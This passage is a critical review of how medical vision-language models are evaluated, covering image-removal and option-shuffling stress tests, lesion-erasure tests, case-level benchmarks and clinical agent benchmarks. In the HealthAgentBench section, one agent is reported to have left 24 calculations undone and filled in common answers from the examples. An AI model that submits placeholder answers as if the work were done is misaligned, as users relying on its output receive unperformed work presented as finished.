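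A model's answer should change when an alteration changes the correct answer, and otherwise stay the same. For the X-ray with a pleural effusion, moving "pleural effusion" from option A to option D should make no difference, but replacing the image with an X-ray of healthy lungs should change the model's answer. An evaluator needs both kinds of alteration, because a model that gives the same answer to everything would get a perfect score on a test that only used alterations that keep the correct answer the same.

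Accuracy can stay the same after an alteration even when many answers change. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right both before and after the options are shuffled may have given the same answers each time, or it may have lost 20 correct answers and gained 20 others. It is better to count the answers that changed and compare that number with how many change when the original questions are repeated, since many models vary between runs. *ModaLens* (2026) describes a test that counts changes in this way. The test keeps the text the same but replaces each chest X-ray with one from another study, nearly always of the same patient. It separately counts cases where the replacement changes the label of the finding.

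Whether an alteration should affect a model's answer can be debatable. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) describes tests that change the order of MRI slices. Reversing the order keeps neighbouring slices together, so the diagnosis should not change. Shuffling the slices at random breaks up structures that run through several of them, so a changed answer is easier to excuse.

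### The Microsoft stress tests

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran a particularly wide set of these tests in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). They tested six models on the image quizzes of two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question has a short case description, one or more images and several options. The figures below come from the September 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published a journal version in June 2026.

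They began by removing the images. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

Most JAMA questions evidently don't need the image. The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed do need it, many worded as little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would score 20%. If all 175 are among the 743 NEJM questions in the table, they are less than a quarter of the set but account for about half of the correct answers GPT-5 lost when the images were removed.

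GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, because it usually refused to answer, as it had in the Italian study.

### Reordering and replacing the options

GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right without the image, when guessing would give about 35. If the case descriptions held no clues, as the team intended, the model must have used the options or its memory to do better than guessing. Gu, Fu and colleagues therefore kept each correct answer but reordered the options, replaced one distractor with "Unknown", or replaced one to four distractors with options from other questions in the set.

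| Version of the 175 questions | GPT-5, no image | GPT-5, image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7 | 66.3 | 37.1 | 67.4 |
| Options reordered | 32.0 | 70.9 | 33.1 | 70.3 |
| One distractor becomes "Unknown" | 42.9 | 71.7 | 45.7 | 69.7 |
| One distractor replaced | 33.1 | 69.7 | 38.9 | 72.0 |
| Two replaced | 29.2 | 73.7 | 35.4 | 73.7 |
| Three replaced | 24.3 | 86.3 | 26.9 | 82.3 |
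| All four replaced | 20.0 | 90.9 | 17.1 | 92.6 |

Reordering the options is the least convincing of these tests. After reordering, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the image and eight more right with it. The team takes the drop as a sign that GPT-5 relied on the position of the options, and attributes the gain mainly to chance. But the two changes are almost the same size, so chance could explain both. The team also reports that reordering lowered every model's score without the image, but o4-mini's stayed at 33.7%.

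The results for replaced distractors are much stronger. Without the image, accuracy fell steadily to about chance. If the models had been guessing from a general sense of which diagnoses tend to be the answer in such quizzes, they should have kept some advantage when the distractors came from other questions, but they kept none. The original options must therefore have helped as a set. The models may have recognised the questions, which are public, by their options, or the options may have revealed the answer because question writers choose distractors that resemble it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves reading an image.

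When the models could see the image, the same replacements made the questions easier. A rash in a photograph is easy to diagnose if the other four options are diseases of the brain, lungs, bones and gut. CrossMed's scores fell when its distractors matched the target more closely. GPT-5's accuracy varied by 25 points on the same images with the same correct answers, so a difference of that size between two tasks could come entirely from their distractors.

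"Unknown" was arguably the best answer when there was no image, but the models seldom seem to have chosen it. A model that ignores it and guesses among the other four options would score 25% instead of 20%, so GPT-5's five-point gain is about what one would expect from guessing. The team reports a gain for every model, but their table shows o3 falling from 37.7% to 34.3%.

### Swapping the image

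The next test changes the correct answer to 40 NEJM questions by replacing each image with one that fits a distractor, without altering the text. The team found the new images through Google Image Search and checked by hand that each matched its label.

| Model | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
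| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Gu, Fu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers and fail to revise their predictions. The percentages are consistent with 120 answers per condition, so the team probably collected three per question. With only 40 different questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about 15 points, but a drop of 32 points is too large to be explained by chance.

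The conclusion is harder to accept. A model that kept its old answer after the image changed would score close to zero, because that answer is now wrong. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it used the new image at least half the time.

The published examples also suggest that many of the errors were misreadings of the new image. They cover three questions, each with three swapped images, answered by five models. Of the 45 replies, 18 were correct, 12 gave the answer to the original question, and 15 chose another wrong diagnosis. When the team replaced a picture of a Chiari malformation, in which brain tissue extends into the spinal canal, with one of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models chose Paget disease. An ambiguous or mislabelled picture would explain this better than a tendency to repeat the original answer. Three questions picked as illustrations can't give reliable rates, but they show why an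 evaluator should count repeats of the original answer separately from other errors.

The swapped images may also be harder to read, as the team acknowledges. An evaluator could check this by replacing the original with another image of the same disease. If accuracy falls just as much, the new images are harder or the model had memorised the old ones. Lotfinia and colleagues used this control in a chest X-ray study, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient that had either the same label or the opposite one, and had radiologists read the altered cases too. When the new X-ray had the opposite label, several systems still often gave the answer that had been correct for the original.

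### Explanations and a misleading robustness score

The Microsoft team also asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD. This lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. Raising o3's reasoning effort on OmniMedVQA changed little. In the models' explanations, the researchers found correct answers justified by features that were not in the image, and early misreadings that later steps reinforced. They give examples but no counts, so we can't tell from the audit how common these failures are.

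The team also combined the alteration tests into one robustness score per model, which is 1 minus the average of five measures of fragility. They use the score to argue that newer models can be at least as brittle as older ones. But most of the five measures track how far accuracy drops, so the score will tend to favour weak models. Applied to the team's published tables, the formula gives GPT-4o about 0.95 and GPT-5 about 0.83, even though GPT-5 was more accurate on every version of the questions that included an image. GPT-4o looks robust largely because it refused to answer without images and did poorly on the 40 questions before the swap, so it had little accuracy to lose.

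### Current models and erased lesions

One could object that all these models are old, since GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, dates from August 2025. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, from November 2026, also gives results for nine current commercial models on its images with erased lesions. In a control edit, the editing software fills an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion untouched. The main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG), is

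$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

where "denied" means that the model calls the finding absent or refers the case to a clinician. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0, and so does one that only reacts to traces of editing. A perfect model gets 1.

| Model | Lesion images answered correctly | Erased lesions still reported | ESG |
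|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |

The other six models performed similarly, still reporting 41 to 62% of the 219 erased lesions. When the researchers showed a plain grey image instead, all nine models reported no findings and asked for a better image. An image-removal test would therefore have missed these errors.

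In a sample of 36 erasures, two specialists who were not told which images had been edited still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 erasures they accepted, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7 to 56.1%). The sample is small, but even the lower end of the interval is a high rate of false findings. The models also reported more findings when asked "Is there an abnormality?" than when the question named the finding, though a "yes" to the broader question can be correct if the image shows another abnormality.

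These results show that current models with high accuracy on ordinary images can still miss a change that should reverse the answer. Because they don't repeat the Microsoft tests, they can't show how much GPT-5's successors would improve on those tests.

The study also found that a model trained for such tests can do well on them without improving on unedited images. MedScope-4B, the small model trained on similarly edited images, had an ESG of 0.758. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from the same video and with a polyp in only one frame, its equivalent score was 0.243, the same as its base model's. A later version, whose training also included unedited images, scored 0.612 on similar pairs from a hospital that was new to it.

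### Blur, noise and contrast

Scanners, cameras and file compression degrade images in ways that usually leave the diagnosis unchanged. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduced MediMeta-C, a benchmark that applies seven such corruptions, including noise, motion blur and brightness changes, at five levels of severity to five datasets. The datasets cover blood cell microscopy, mammograms, chest X-rays and two kinds of eye image. The tested models match an image to the best-fitting label and don't write answers, so the results apply only indirectly to current vision-language models.

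They score a model by comparing its errors with those of CLIP, a general image–text model. For corruption *c* at severity *s*, let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images a model gets wrong. The corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{CLIP}}}$$

They multiply it by 100 and average it over the corruptions. CLIP always gets 100, and lower is better.

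This measure mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. On the blood cells, CLIP was right on 17.8% of clean images and 18.4% of corrupted ones, and the medical model BioMedCLIP was right on 8.6% and 8.3%. Guessing among the eight cell types would be right 12.5% of the time. Corruption barely changed the models' accuracy because they couldn't do the task even on clean images.

RobustMedCLIP, the researchers' own model, had the best score on the blood cells, at 70.1. Their figures imply that its accuracy fell from about 80% on clean images to about 43% on corrupted ones, by far the largest drop of any model compared. It was still the most accurate, but it had also trained on clean images from the same datasets. Reporting clean accuracy, corrupted accuracy and the chance level side by side would have made this clear.

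### Questions that a model should reject

Some alterations leave a question with no good answer, and the model should notice. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MedVH* with questions about chest X-rays. They replaced the X-ray with an unrelated medical image, removed the correct option so that "None of the above" became correct, or asked about a feature that the X-ray doesn't show. In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of altered questions that the model rejected, and the second is its accuracy on ordinary questions.

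| Alteration | GPT-4V | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med | CheXagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated image | 97.8 / 24.4 | 1.4 / 34.4 | 11.0 / 21.6 | 15.4 / 41.0 |
| No correct option | 24.4 / 26.2 | 47.8 / 28.0 | 2.8 / 16.4 | 25.8 / 45.8 |
| False premise | 35.6 / 18.6 | 2.0 / 36.6 | 0.4 / 16.8 | 18.2 / 54.0 |

CheXagent, a model trained for chest X-rays, answered ordinary questions best but rejected fewer than one in five false premises. Gu, Chen and colleagues conclude that medical models are more prone to such errors than general ones. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that GPT-4V was much better than the rest at spotting unrelated images. LLaVA, also a general model, rejected fewer unrelated images than any of the medical models. Its 47.8% for missing options is not evidence of skill, because it tends to choose "None of the above" whenever it can.

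In another test, each model was given a suggested answer and asked to explain whether it was right. CheXagent disagreed with 96.4% of wrong suggestions, but also with 76.8% of correct ones. Without the correct suggestions as a control, it would have seemed almost immune to misleading advice. GPT-4V disagreed with 74.6% of wrong suggestions and 53.4% of correct ones. LLaVA-Med disagreed with correct suggestions more often than with wrong ones (54.0% against 30.8%).

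Small changes in wording also affected these results. When "None of the above" replaced a more specific phrase, such as one meaning that the question did not suit the image, GPT-4V rejected fewer of the altered questions and LLaVA rejected more. These effects were milder than the effect of wording on MedGemma.

### Which alterations bear on transfer

Reordering the options, rewording the question and corrupting the image do not change the task, so they test robustness within one task. They still matter in a study of transfer, because difficulty with an unfamiliar format can look like a failure to transfer. Repeating each task in several formats would show whether the format is causing the apparent failure.

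MedVH's altered questions come closer to testing transfer because they change what the model has to decide. A model that can locate an effusion should also be able to recognize when there is none, but training on ordinary questions may never have required it to. CheXagent's results suggest that a model with the first skill doesn't reliably have the second.

*Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) provides a small experiment on transfer between tasks. In each of the paper's 65,464 tests, a model has to choose the right caption for an image from two options. The wrong caption has one medical term replaced with a random term from the same category, such as "plain x-ray" with "arteriography". Most wrong captions are therefore nonsensical, and a model with basic knowledge should reject them.

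The four models they tested, all from 2022 or 2023, scored between 49.7% and 61.8%, when guessing would earn 50%. LLaVA-Med's 54.3% covers only the 48.4% of tests that it answered in the required form. The researchers then trained it on the tests from one category, so that it learned the form, and used the other 14 categories to compare three versions:

| Training of LLaVA-Med | Accuracy on the other 14 categories |
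|---|---|
| Caption tests from one category | 65.1% |
| The same, plus SLAKE questions | 60.2% |
| The same, plus PathVQA questions | 69.7% |

Training on medical questions helped with choosing captions in one case and hurt by about as much in the other. Limanond and colleagues suggest that the kinds of image in the two sets may explain the difference. But SLAKE consists of radiology images, as does much of the captions' source material, so the kind of image should have favoured SLAKE. The size of the sets may matter more, since PathVQA has more than twice as many questions.

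It is also unclear how much of the skill depends on the image. LLaVA-Med receives both captions together and could pick the less absurd one without using the image. The researchers argue that its low score rules this out, but a weak model's failure doesn't show that a better-trained version would fail too. Running the three versions without images would have shown how much the images contribute.

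Outside its stress tests, the Microsoft study also contains some evidence on transfer. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on both OmniMedVQA and NEJM, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher on all five measures of chest X-ray report writing. Its RadGraph F1 was 0.153 against GPT-5's 0.140, and both were far behind the specialised model MedVERSA, at 0.273. Large gains in answering questions therefore came with no measurable gain in writing reports. GPT-5's reports may be better than these scores indicate, though, because such measures agree poorly with radiologists' judgments.

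Gu, Fu and colleagues also had three clinicians score each benchmark from 1 to 3 on ten points, half about reasoning (such as the number of steps) and half about the image (such as how much detail matters). These scores could help an evaluator choose tasks that differ in what they require. The clinicians' agreement was good, with a chance-adjusted kappa of 0.67 to 0.90. They rated NEJM as demanding in both respects, JAMA as demanding in reasoning but mostly answerable from text, VQA-RAD as dependent on the image but simple in reasoning, and OmniMedVQA as low in both. By these ratings, a model trained on OmniMedVQA would show much broader transfer by improving on NEJM than by improving on VQA-RAD.

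## Testing whole cases and clinical workflows

In most of the tests described so far, a model gets one question and everything it needs to answer it. A doctor caring for a patient with a pleural effusion has to piece together the history, decide whether to order a CT scan, compare the new images with last month's, look up blood results, and then commit to a diagnosis and a treatment. A mistake at one step can also affect later ones. For example, a doctor who doesn't notice that the effusion has doubled in a month may never look for the tumour causing it.

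A model could do well on separate questions about each of these steps and still handle the whole case badly, because each question starts from correct information.

### How errors build up

Suppose a case has five steps, a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The share of cases it completes without a mistake is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

The model fails 41% of cases even though none of its skills is weak, so a low score on whole cases doesn't by itself show that a model can't combine its skills.

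Errors are rarely independent, though. This model would complete 90% of cases if its errors all fell on the same hard cases, and 50% if no two errors fell on the same case. *CaseScope* (2026), a pathology test with several microscope images per case, illustrates how much errors can overlap. Four proprietary models chose the right diagnosis from ten options in 57 to 78% of cases, and in 32 to 62% when they had to get it right with the options in each of ten different orders. If errors were independent, even a model with 78% accuracy would be right in all ten orders only about 8% of the time. Different steps have less in common than ten versions of one question, so their errors probably overlap less.

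The calculation also counts a case as failed if the model makes any mistake, but a model can misread a scan and still name the right disease. Evaluators have to decide whether to score the final answer, every step, or both.

### Cases that unfold in rounds

Xu, Huang and colleagues, in *MedAtlas*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, built a benchmark of 804 cases with 5,632 images. Each case begins with a written history. The model then gets a first set of images, such as X-rays, with questions about them, and later rounds add other images, such as an MRI scan, with questions that build on the earlier ones. The model also has to describe the findings and give a diagnosis. These are the results for four of the 11 models, most of them from 2025:

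| Model | Closed questions | Open questions | Diagnosis | Chain score | Round-two ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.8% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 1.30 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.1% | 31.2% | 34.0% | 1.94 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 34.2% | 30.7% | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Kimi | 63.6% | 15.3% | 8.1% | 1.94 | 0.72 |

The best model answered three quarters of the closed questions correctly but diagnosed only about a third of the cases. Some of that gap comes from the format, since guessing would probably get about a third of the closed questions right.

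The chain score measures how many rounds, counting from the first, a model gets completely right, with more weight for later rounds. The last column is meant to measure whether errors spread:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{round-two accuracy after an error in round one}}{\text{round-two accuracy after a correct round one}}$$

Xu and colleagues treat a ratio below about 0.7 as a sign of substantial error propagation. But the two accuracies come from different cases, and the cases a model gets wrong in round one are likely to be harder. Suppose half the cases are easy, so that a model gets 90% right in either round, and half are hard, so that it gets 30% right. Even if round one has no effect on round two, accuracy in round two will be 75% after a correct answer and 37.5% after a wrong one, a ratio of 0.5. A better test would run round two twice on the same cases, once with correct answers to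 round one in the conversation and once with wrong ones.

Other results in *MedAtlas* also call for caution. Kimi's accuracy on closed questions was 12 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4's, but its chain score was much higher, which is hard to explain. Two different models, InternVL3-78B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, have identical scores for diagnosis and for every measure of the findings, which looks like a copying error. DeepSeek V3, which its developer released as a text-only model, had the third-best diagnosis score. If it worked from text alone, the cases may depend much less on their images than the design suggests.

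Long conversations also test memory. For *MedMT-Bench*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 medical conversations averaging 22 rounds. Some discuss several patients and end with a question such as "How should he be treated?", so the model has to work out which patient is meant. GPT-5 scored highest of 17 models, at 59.75%. Because the team kept questions that several models had failed, the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary conversations. Models can also use new information well. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), o3 and GPT-4o received 377 published cases one event at a time, about eight events per case, and their diagnoses became more accurate with each event.

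### Telling a weak skill from a failure to combine skills

To find out why a model fails whole cases, an evaluator can first score each step alone, with correct information from the earlier steps. The evaluator then runs the whole case, with the model relying on its own earlier answers. In this made-up example, two models complete the same share of cases for different reasons:

| | Model A | Model B |
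|---|---|---|
| Find the abnormality | 90% | 65% |
| Compare it with the earlier scan, given the correct finding | 90% | 80% |
| Diagnose, given both correct answers | 85% | 80% |
| Expected for the whole case, if errors are independent | 69% | 42% |
| Actual result for the whole case | 41% | 41% |

Model B completes about as many cases as expected from its separate skills, so its developer should work on its weakest skill, finding abnormalities. Model A has good separate skills but loses 28 points when it has to use them together. It may fail to use earlier findings, rely too heavily on its own mistakes, or stop before the case is finished.

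The expected figure assumes independent errors, so comparing case by case is safer. The evaluator takes the cases in which the model got every step right when the steps were tested separately, and counts how many of those it also completes as a whole. Repeated runs are useful, since a model may fail some of these cases just because its answers vary.

The next stage is to supply the correct answer to one step and rerun the rest of each case. If the score rises sharply, errors at that step were causing the model to fail many cases. The supplied answer must contain only what that step should produce. A correct description of a scan that also hints at the diagnosis would make image reading look like a bigger problem than it is.

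### What happens when experts supply the findings

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) comes closest to this procedure. It has 211 brain and spine imaging cases, of which the researchers used 191 to test 13 models. The model starts with only the patient's history. At each turn it asks for a scan in its own words, receives the images if the case includes them, and updates a list of four possible diagnoses with probabilities. The researchers then removed one difficulty at a time for a selection of the models:

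| What the model receives | Diagnosis score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| History only | 0.26 |
| The scans it asks for | 0.39 |
| All the images at once | 0.42 |
| The scans one by one, in the order physicians prefer | 0.44 |
| The scans it asks for, with an expert's findings | 0.58 |

Choosing the scans for the models raised their score by at most 0.05, while giving them an expert's reading of the scans raised it by 0.19, so reading the images was a much bigger obstacle than deciding which ones to request. With the expert's findings, the models also requested 73% of the essential scans, up from 64%, which suggests that misreading one scan had led to poor choices of the next. Even with these findings, the score was only 0.58, so the models had other weaknesses too.

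A model can reach the right diagnosis without enough evidence. Gemini 3 Flash had one of the two best diagnosis scores, 0.54, but it reached an acceptable diagnosis with all the essential scans in only 30.9% of cases. No other model did better on this stricter measure.

*DDx-TRACE* also allows a small test of whether medical adaptation carries over to this kind of work. MedGemma 27B requested 58% of the essential scans, compared with 51% for its base model, Gemma 3 27B, but its diagnosis score was slightly lower (0.168 against 0.192). With 191 cases, the difference in diagnosis scores could easily be chance. Still, MedGemma showed none of the large gains here that it showed in naming conditions on single X-rays.

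Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical thinking with multiple images*, found that expert findings helped even more. Their 720 test cases have about eight images each, and 30% include follow-up scans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the correct diagnosis from five options 57.2% of the time. When the researchers added a radiologist's summary of the images, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 42 percentage points, to about 88%, and MedGemma 27B's rose by 41.5 points, to about 76%.

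These gains probably overstate how much poor image reading hurts performance. The summaries come from published Eurorad teaching cases, whose authors knew the diagnosis and may have stressed the findings that point to it. The same concern applies to *DDx-TRACE*, which also draws on Eurorad.

When the models wrote their own notes on the images before answering, their accuracy fell, by 7 to 9.5 points for GPT-5. The notes, meant to help, often missed details such as the side or exact position of a finding. The models probably relied on their own mistakes, which is direct evidence of one step harming the next.

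### Seven tasks on the same patients

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, divided the work of an orthopaedic doctor into seven tasks, with 1,245 questions in total. Two tasks use exam questions about medical knowledge and written case notes. The other five use 203 real cases from eight Chinese hospitals: interpreting an image, making a diagnosis, explaining it, planning treatment and explaining the plan.

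GPT-4o scored 86.8% on knowledge and 95.0% on case notes. The leading vision-language models scored 20 to 40% on image interpretation, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. None reached 60% on diagnosis or treatment, and GPT-4o scored 3.9% when it had to explain its treatment plan. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the pattern across tasks is informative. The best models did better at diagnosing patients than at interpreting the images alone, even though the diagnosis task had no answer options, probably because they relied heavily on the written history.

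Wang and colleagues also gave text-only models the same cases with a radiologist's report in place of each image. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGPT, diagnosed 70.0% and 83.3% correctly. This again suggests that image reading is the weak step, but the evidence is less clear than in the studies above because both the models and the input changed. In another test, the researchers paired each history with an image of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury with a shoulder scan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 35.0% of the mismatches and GPT-4o detected 8.8%.

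### Agents that use tools

A hospital CT scan or pathology slide is often too large to give to a model whole. An agent is a model that can run programs and open files over many steps, so it can look through such data by itself. In *HealthAgentBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six agents at Microsoft Research on 75 tasks in nine categories, with one attempt per task. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 tasks (57.3%), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 each, and Claude Opus 5, the weakest, completed 24. With only 75 tasks, the 95% interval for the best result runs from about 46 to 68%, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

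Five of the categories involve images:

| Task | Tasks passed, lowest and highest agent | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mark tumour areas on a pathology slide | 5 and 9 of 10 | F1 of at least 0.90 |
| Correct errors in a chest X-ray report | 3 and 6 of 10 | No significant error left |
| Pick out the slides that contain tumour | 2 and 6 of 10 | Exactly the right set |
| Identify abnormalities on a chest CT | 1 and 3 of 10 | Every label correct |
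| Answer questions about a knee MRI | 0 and 2 of 10 | All six answers correct |

The agents seem much worse at CT and MRI tasks than at marking tumours, but the pass rules also differ. An agent that answered each MRI question correctly 76% of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 20% of the MRI tasks, which is the highest pass rate any agent achieved. Whole-task scores should therefore appear next to the accuracy on individual answers, which Liu and colleagues also report. They found that agents often disagreed with the reference even after inspecting the relevant part of a scan. This suggests that agents have trouble recognising abnormalities, although how they display the slices may also matter.

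*HealthAgentBench* includes an unusually direct test of the effect of combining tasks. It presents the same 51 questions about hospital records both as five separate tasks and as one large task.

| Agent's model | Correct when separate | Correct when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40 | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 37 |
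| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 27 |

Opus 5 had the skills, since it answered 48 questions correctly in the separate tasks. In the combined task, it left 24 calculations undone and filled in the most common answers from the examples. The newer Claude models divided the work among several copies of themselves and lost no accuracy. However, the questions involve no images, and none depends on the answer to another. The test therefore shows that current agents can manage a large workload, but not that they can keep a misread scan from leading to a wrong decision later.

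Agents also have trouble with long tasks in patient records. *PhysicianBench* requires an agent to retrieve data, take clinical actions and document them. The best of 13 agents completed 46% of tasks, and the best open model completed 19%. *HealthAdminBench* splits 135 administrative tasks into subtasks that a program can check separately. This shows where a failed task went wrong, so the design would also suit image-based work.

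### ClinEdge and its hard cases

*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven public AI systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same 32 real patient cases, mostly in orthopaedics. A surgeon graded the 224 answers against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. To pass a multiple-choice case, a system also had to read the image correctly.

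Only 47 answers (21.0%) passed. The best systems passed eight of the 32 cases, and all seven systems failed the same 11. One control case shows why grading the steps matters. All seven systems chose the right option in that case, where the history conflicted with the image, but three of them had misread the image.

One of Sharma and colleagues' main conclusions is that the systems stop reading an image at the first finding. On a hip X-ray, all seven missed a second, hidden fracture. But the conclusion comes from the graders' notes, and the study doesn't measure how often systems stop early. In a published case with two fractures, only one of the seven clearly did so, finding the thigh fracture but missing the kneecap. Two systems found both fractures, and three failed to make a correct diagnosis. The researchers sensibly propose measuring what share of the findings in an image a system reports.

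Every case had to contain something the clinicians expected to make a model fail, so the 21% pass rate does not estimate how these systems perform on ordinary patients. The study also has no comparison group of doctors. The systems tended to fail the same cases, so the 224 grades carry about as much information as 94 independent ones, which widens the 95% interval from the published 16 to 27% to roughly 13 to 29%.

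Two other findings are weaker than they look. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong option, which Sharma and colleagues take as evidence that a second system offers little protection. But several of the wrong options were answers that systems had given earlier in free text, and this design made shared errors more likely. The study also presented six cases in both formats, and 16 of 42 verdicts changed between the two. The researchers attribute this to format, although they also noticed that systems sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question on another day. Without repeated runs in each format, the effect of format can't be separated from this variation.

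One of the researchers works at a company, FutrBridge, and the team may sell evaluations on the 28 unpublished cases. That gives them an interest in showing that current systems fail. They disclose this, and anyone can replay the saved conversations, but outsiders can fully check the grading only on the four published cases.

### Comparisons with clinicians and use in practice

Few studies compare models and clinicians on the same whole cases. Yao and colleagues report that models still perform far worse than clinicians on a manually reviewed subset of cases. However, MedGemma 27B scored higher than physicians in the text-only consultations described earlier.

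Blinded comparisons of AI and human reports have had conflicting results. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, radiologists' reports on MRI scans of the lower spine were better in quality, structure and clarity, although readers, especially non-specialists, sometimes mistook the AI reports for human ones. In *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, a pilot study, readers rated AI reports on follow-up scans of skin cancer patients marginally above those written by humans. Such ratings partly reflect how well a report reads, which doesn't guarantee that it describes the scan correctly.

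In practice, a model usually works with a doctor who can catch its errors before they affect the next step. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a system that drafts a report within about three seconds. A junior radiologist then edits the draft, and a senior radiologist checks and signs it. The researchers also randomly assigned 20 radiologists in a prospective study. Such a trial measures how well doctors work with the model, which is more relevant to a hospital than the model's score alone. A good result could come from a strong model or from careful editing, so it would be weak evidence that the model can handle a case by itself.

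Trials like this need to record more than the quality of the final report. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed studies of AI-written reports and found that the studies covered safety, human oversight and effects on workflow sparsely and inconsistently. The review looked for measures including clinically significant errors, reporting time and the number of corrections. If a trial also recorded which step each correction concerned, it could show whether doctors were mostly fixing misread images or poor conclusions from correct findings.

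## Why skill on one task does not carry over to another

Suppose a model correctly names pleural effusions on chest X-rays but fails when asked to draw a box around one. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The vectors from the image encoder contain too little detail to show where the fluid ends.
- The model has located the fluid but can't turn the location into coordinates.
- Naming and drawing compete for the same weights during training.
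- The training images were too unlike routine clinical scans.
- The model learned to answer from the wording of the questions, so it has little image skill to carry over.

The remedy depends on the cause. A model that only writes coordinates badly needs more practice with coordinates rather than a better encoder, but that practice won't help if the encoder has lost the edge of the fluid. The withheld-task experiments with Med-MAT, Med-R1 and CrossMed (the benchmark by Singh and colleagues) mostly compare final scores, which rarely reveal the cause.

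### Missing detail in the image features

Many image encoders are trained to match images to captions. An encoder can match an X-ray to "left pleural effusion" without recording exactly where the fluid ends, and the language model can't recover a detail that the encoder dropped. If a missing detail is why a model fails at a new task, a classifier trained directly on the encoder's vectors should fail at that task too.

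In *Does Medical Specialization of VLMs Enhance Discriminative Power?*, Takeda and Sakai (2026) ran this kind of test on eight classification datasets. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a linear classifier, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the encoder's output vector. The table shows macro F1 times 100 for two medical encoders and their general counterparts. MedSigLIP is the encoder in MedGemma.

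| Dataset | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med | SigLIP | MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | 92 | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| COVID, CT | 93 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Pneumonia, X-ray | 95 | 95 | 94 | 97 |
| Breast tumours, ultrasound | 75 | 80 | 75 | 79 |
| Breast tumours, microscopy | 89 | 89 | 88 | 90 |
| Cervical cells, microscopy | 53 | 51 | 56 | 60 |
| Diabetic eye disease, grading | 49 | 48 | 42 | 56 |
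| Skin lesions, photographs | 61 | 58 | 61 | 65 |
| Average | 75.9 | 76.1 | 75.1 | 79.9 |

Medical training gave LLaVA-Med no clear advantage, but MedSigLIP beat SigLIP on all eight datasets, by 14 points on grading eye disease, so Takeda and Sakai's conclusion that medical training brings image encoders no clear advantage is too broad. They also suggest that a better text encoder matters more than medical images, because LLM2CLIP, a general model with a large language model as its text encoder, averaged 77.5. But DINOv2, which learned from images alone, averaged 76.6, so a better text encoder can't be the only way to get good features.

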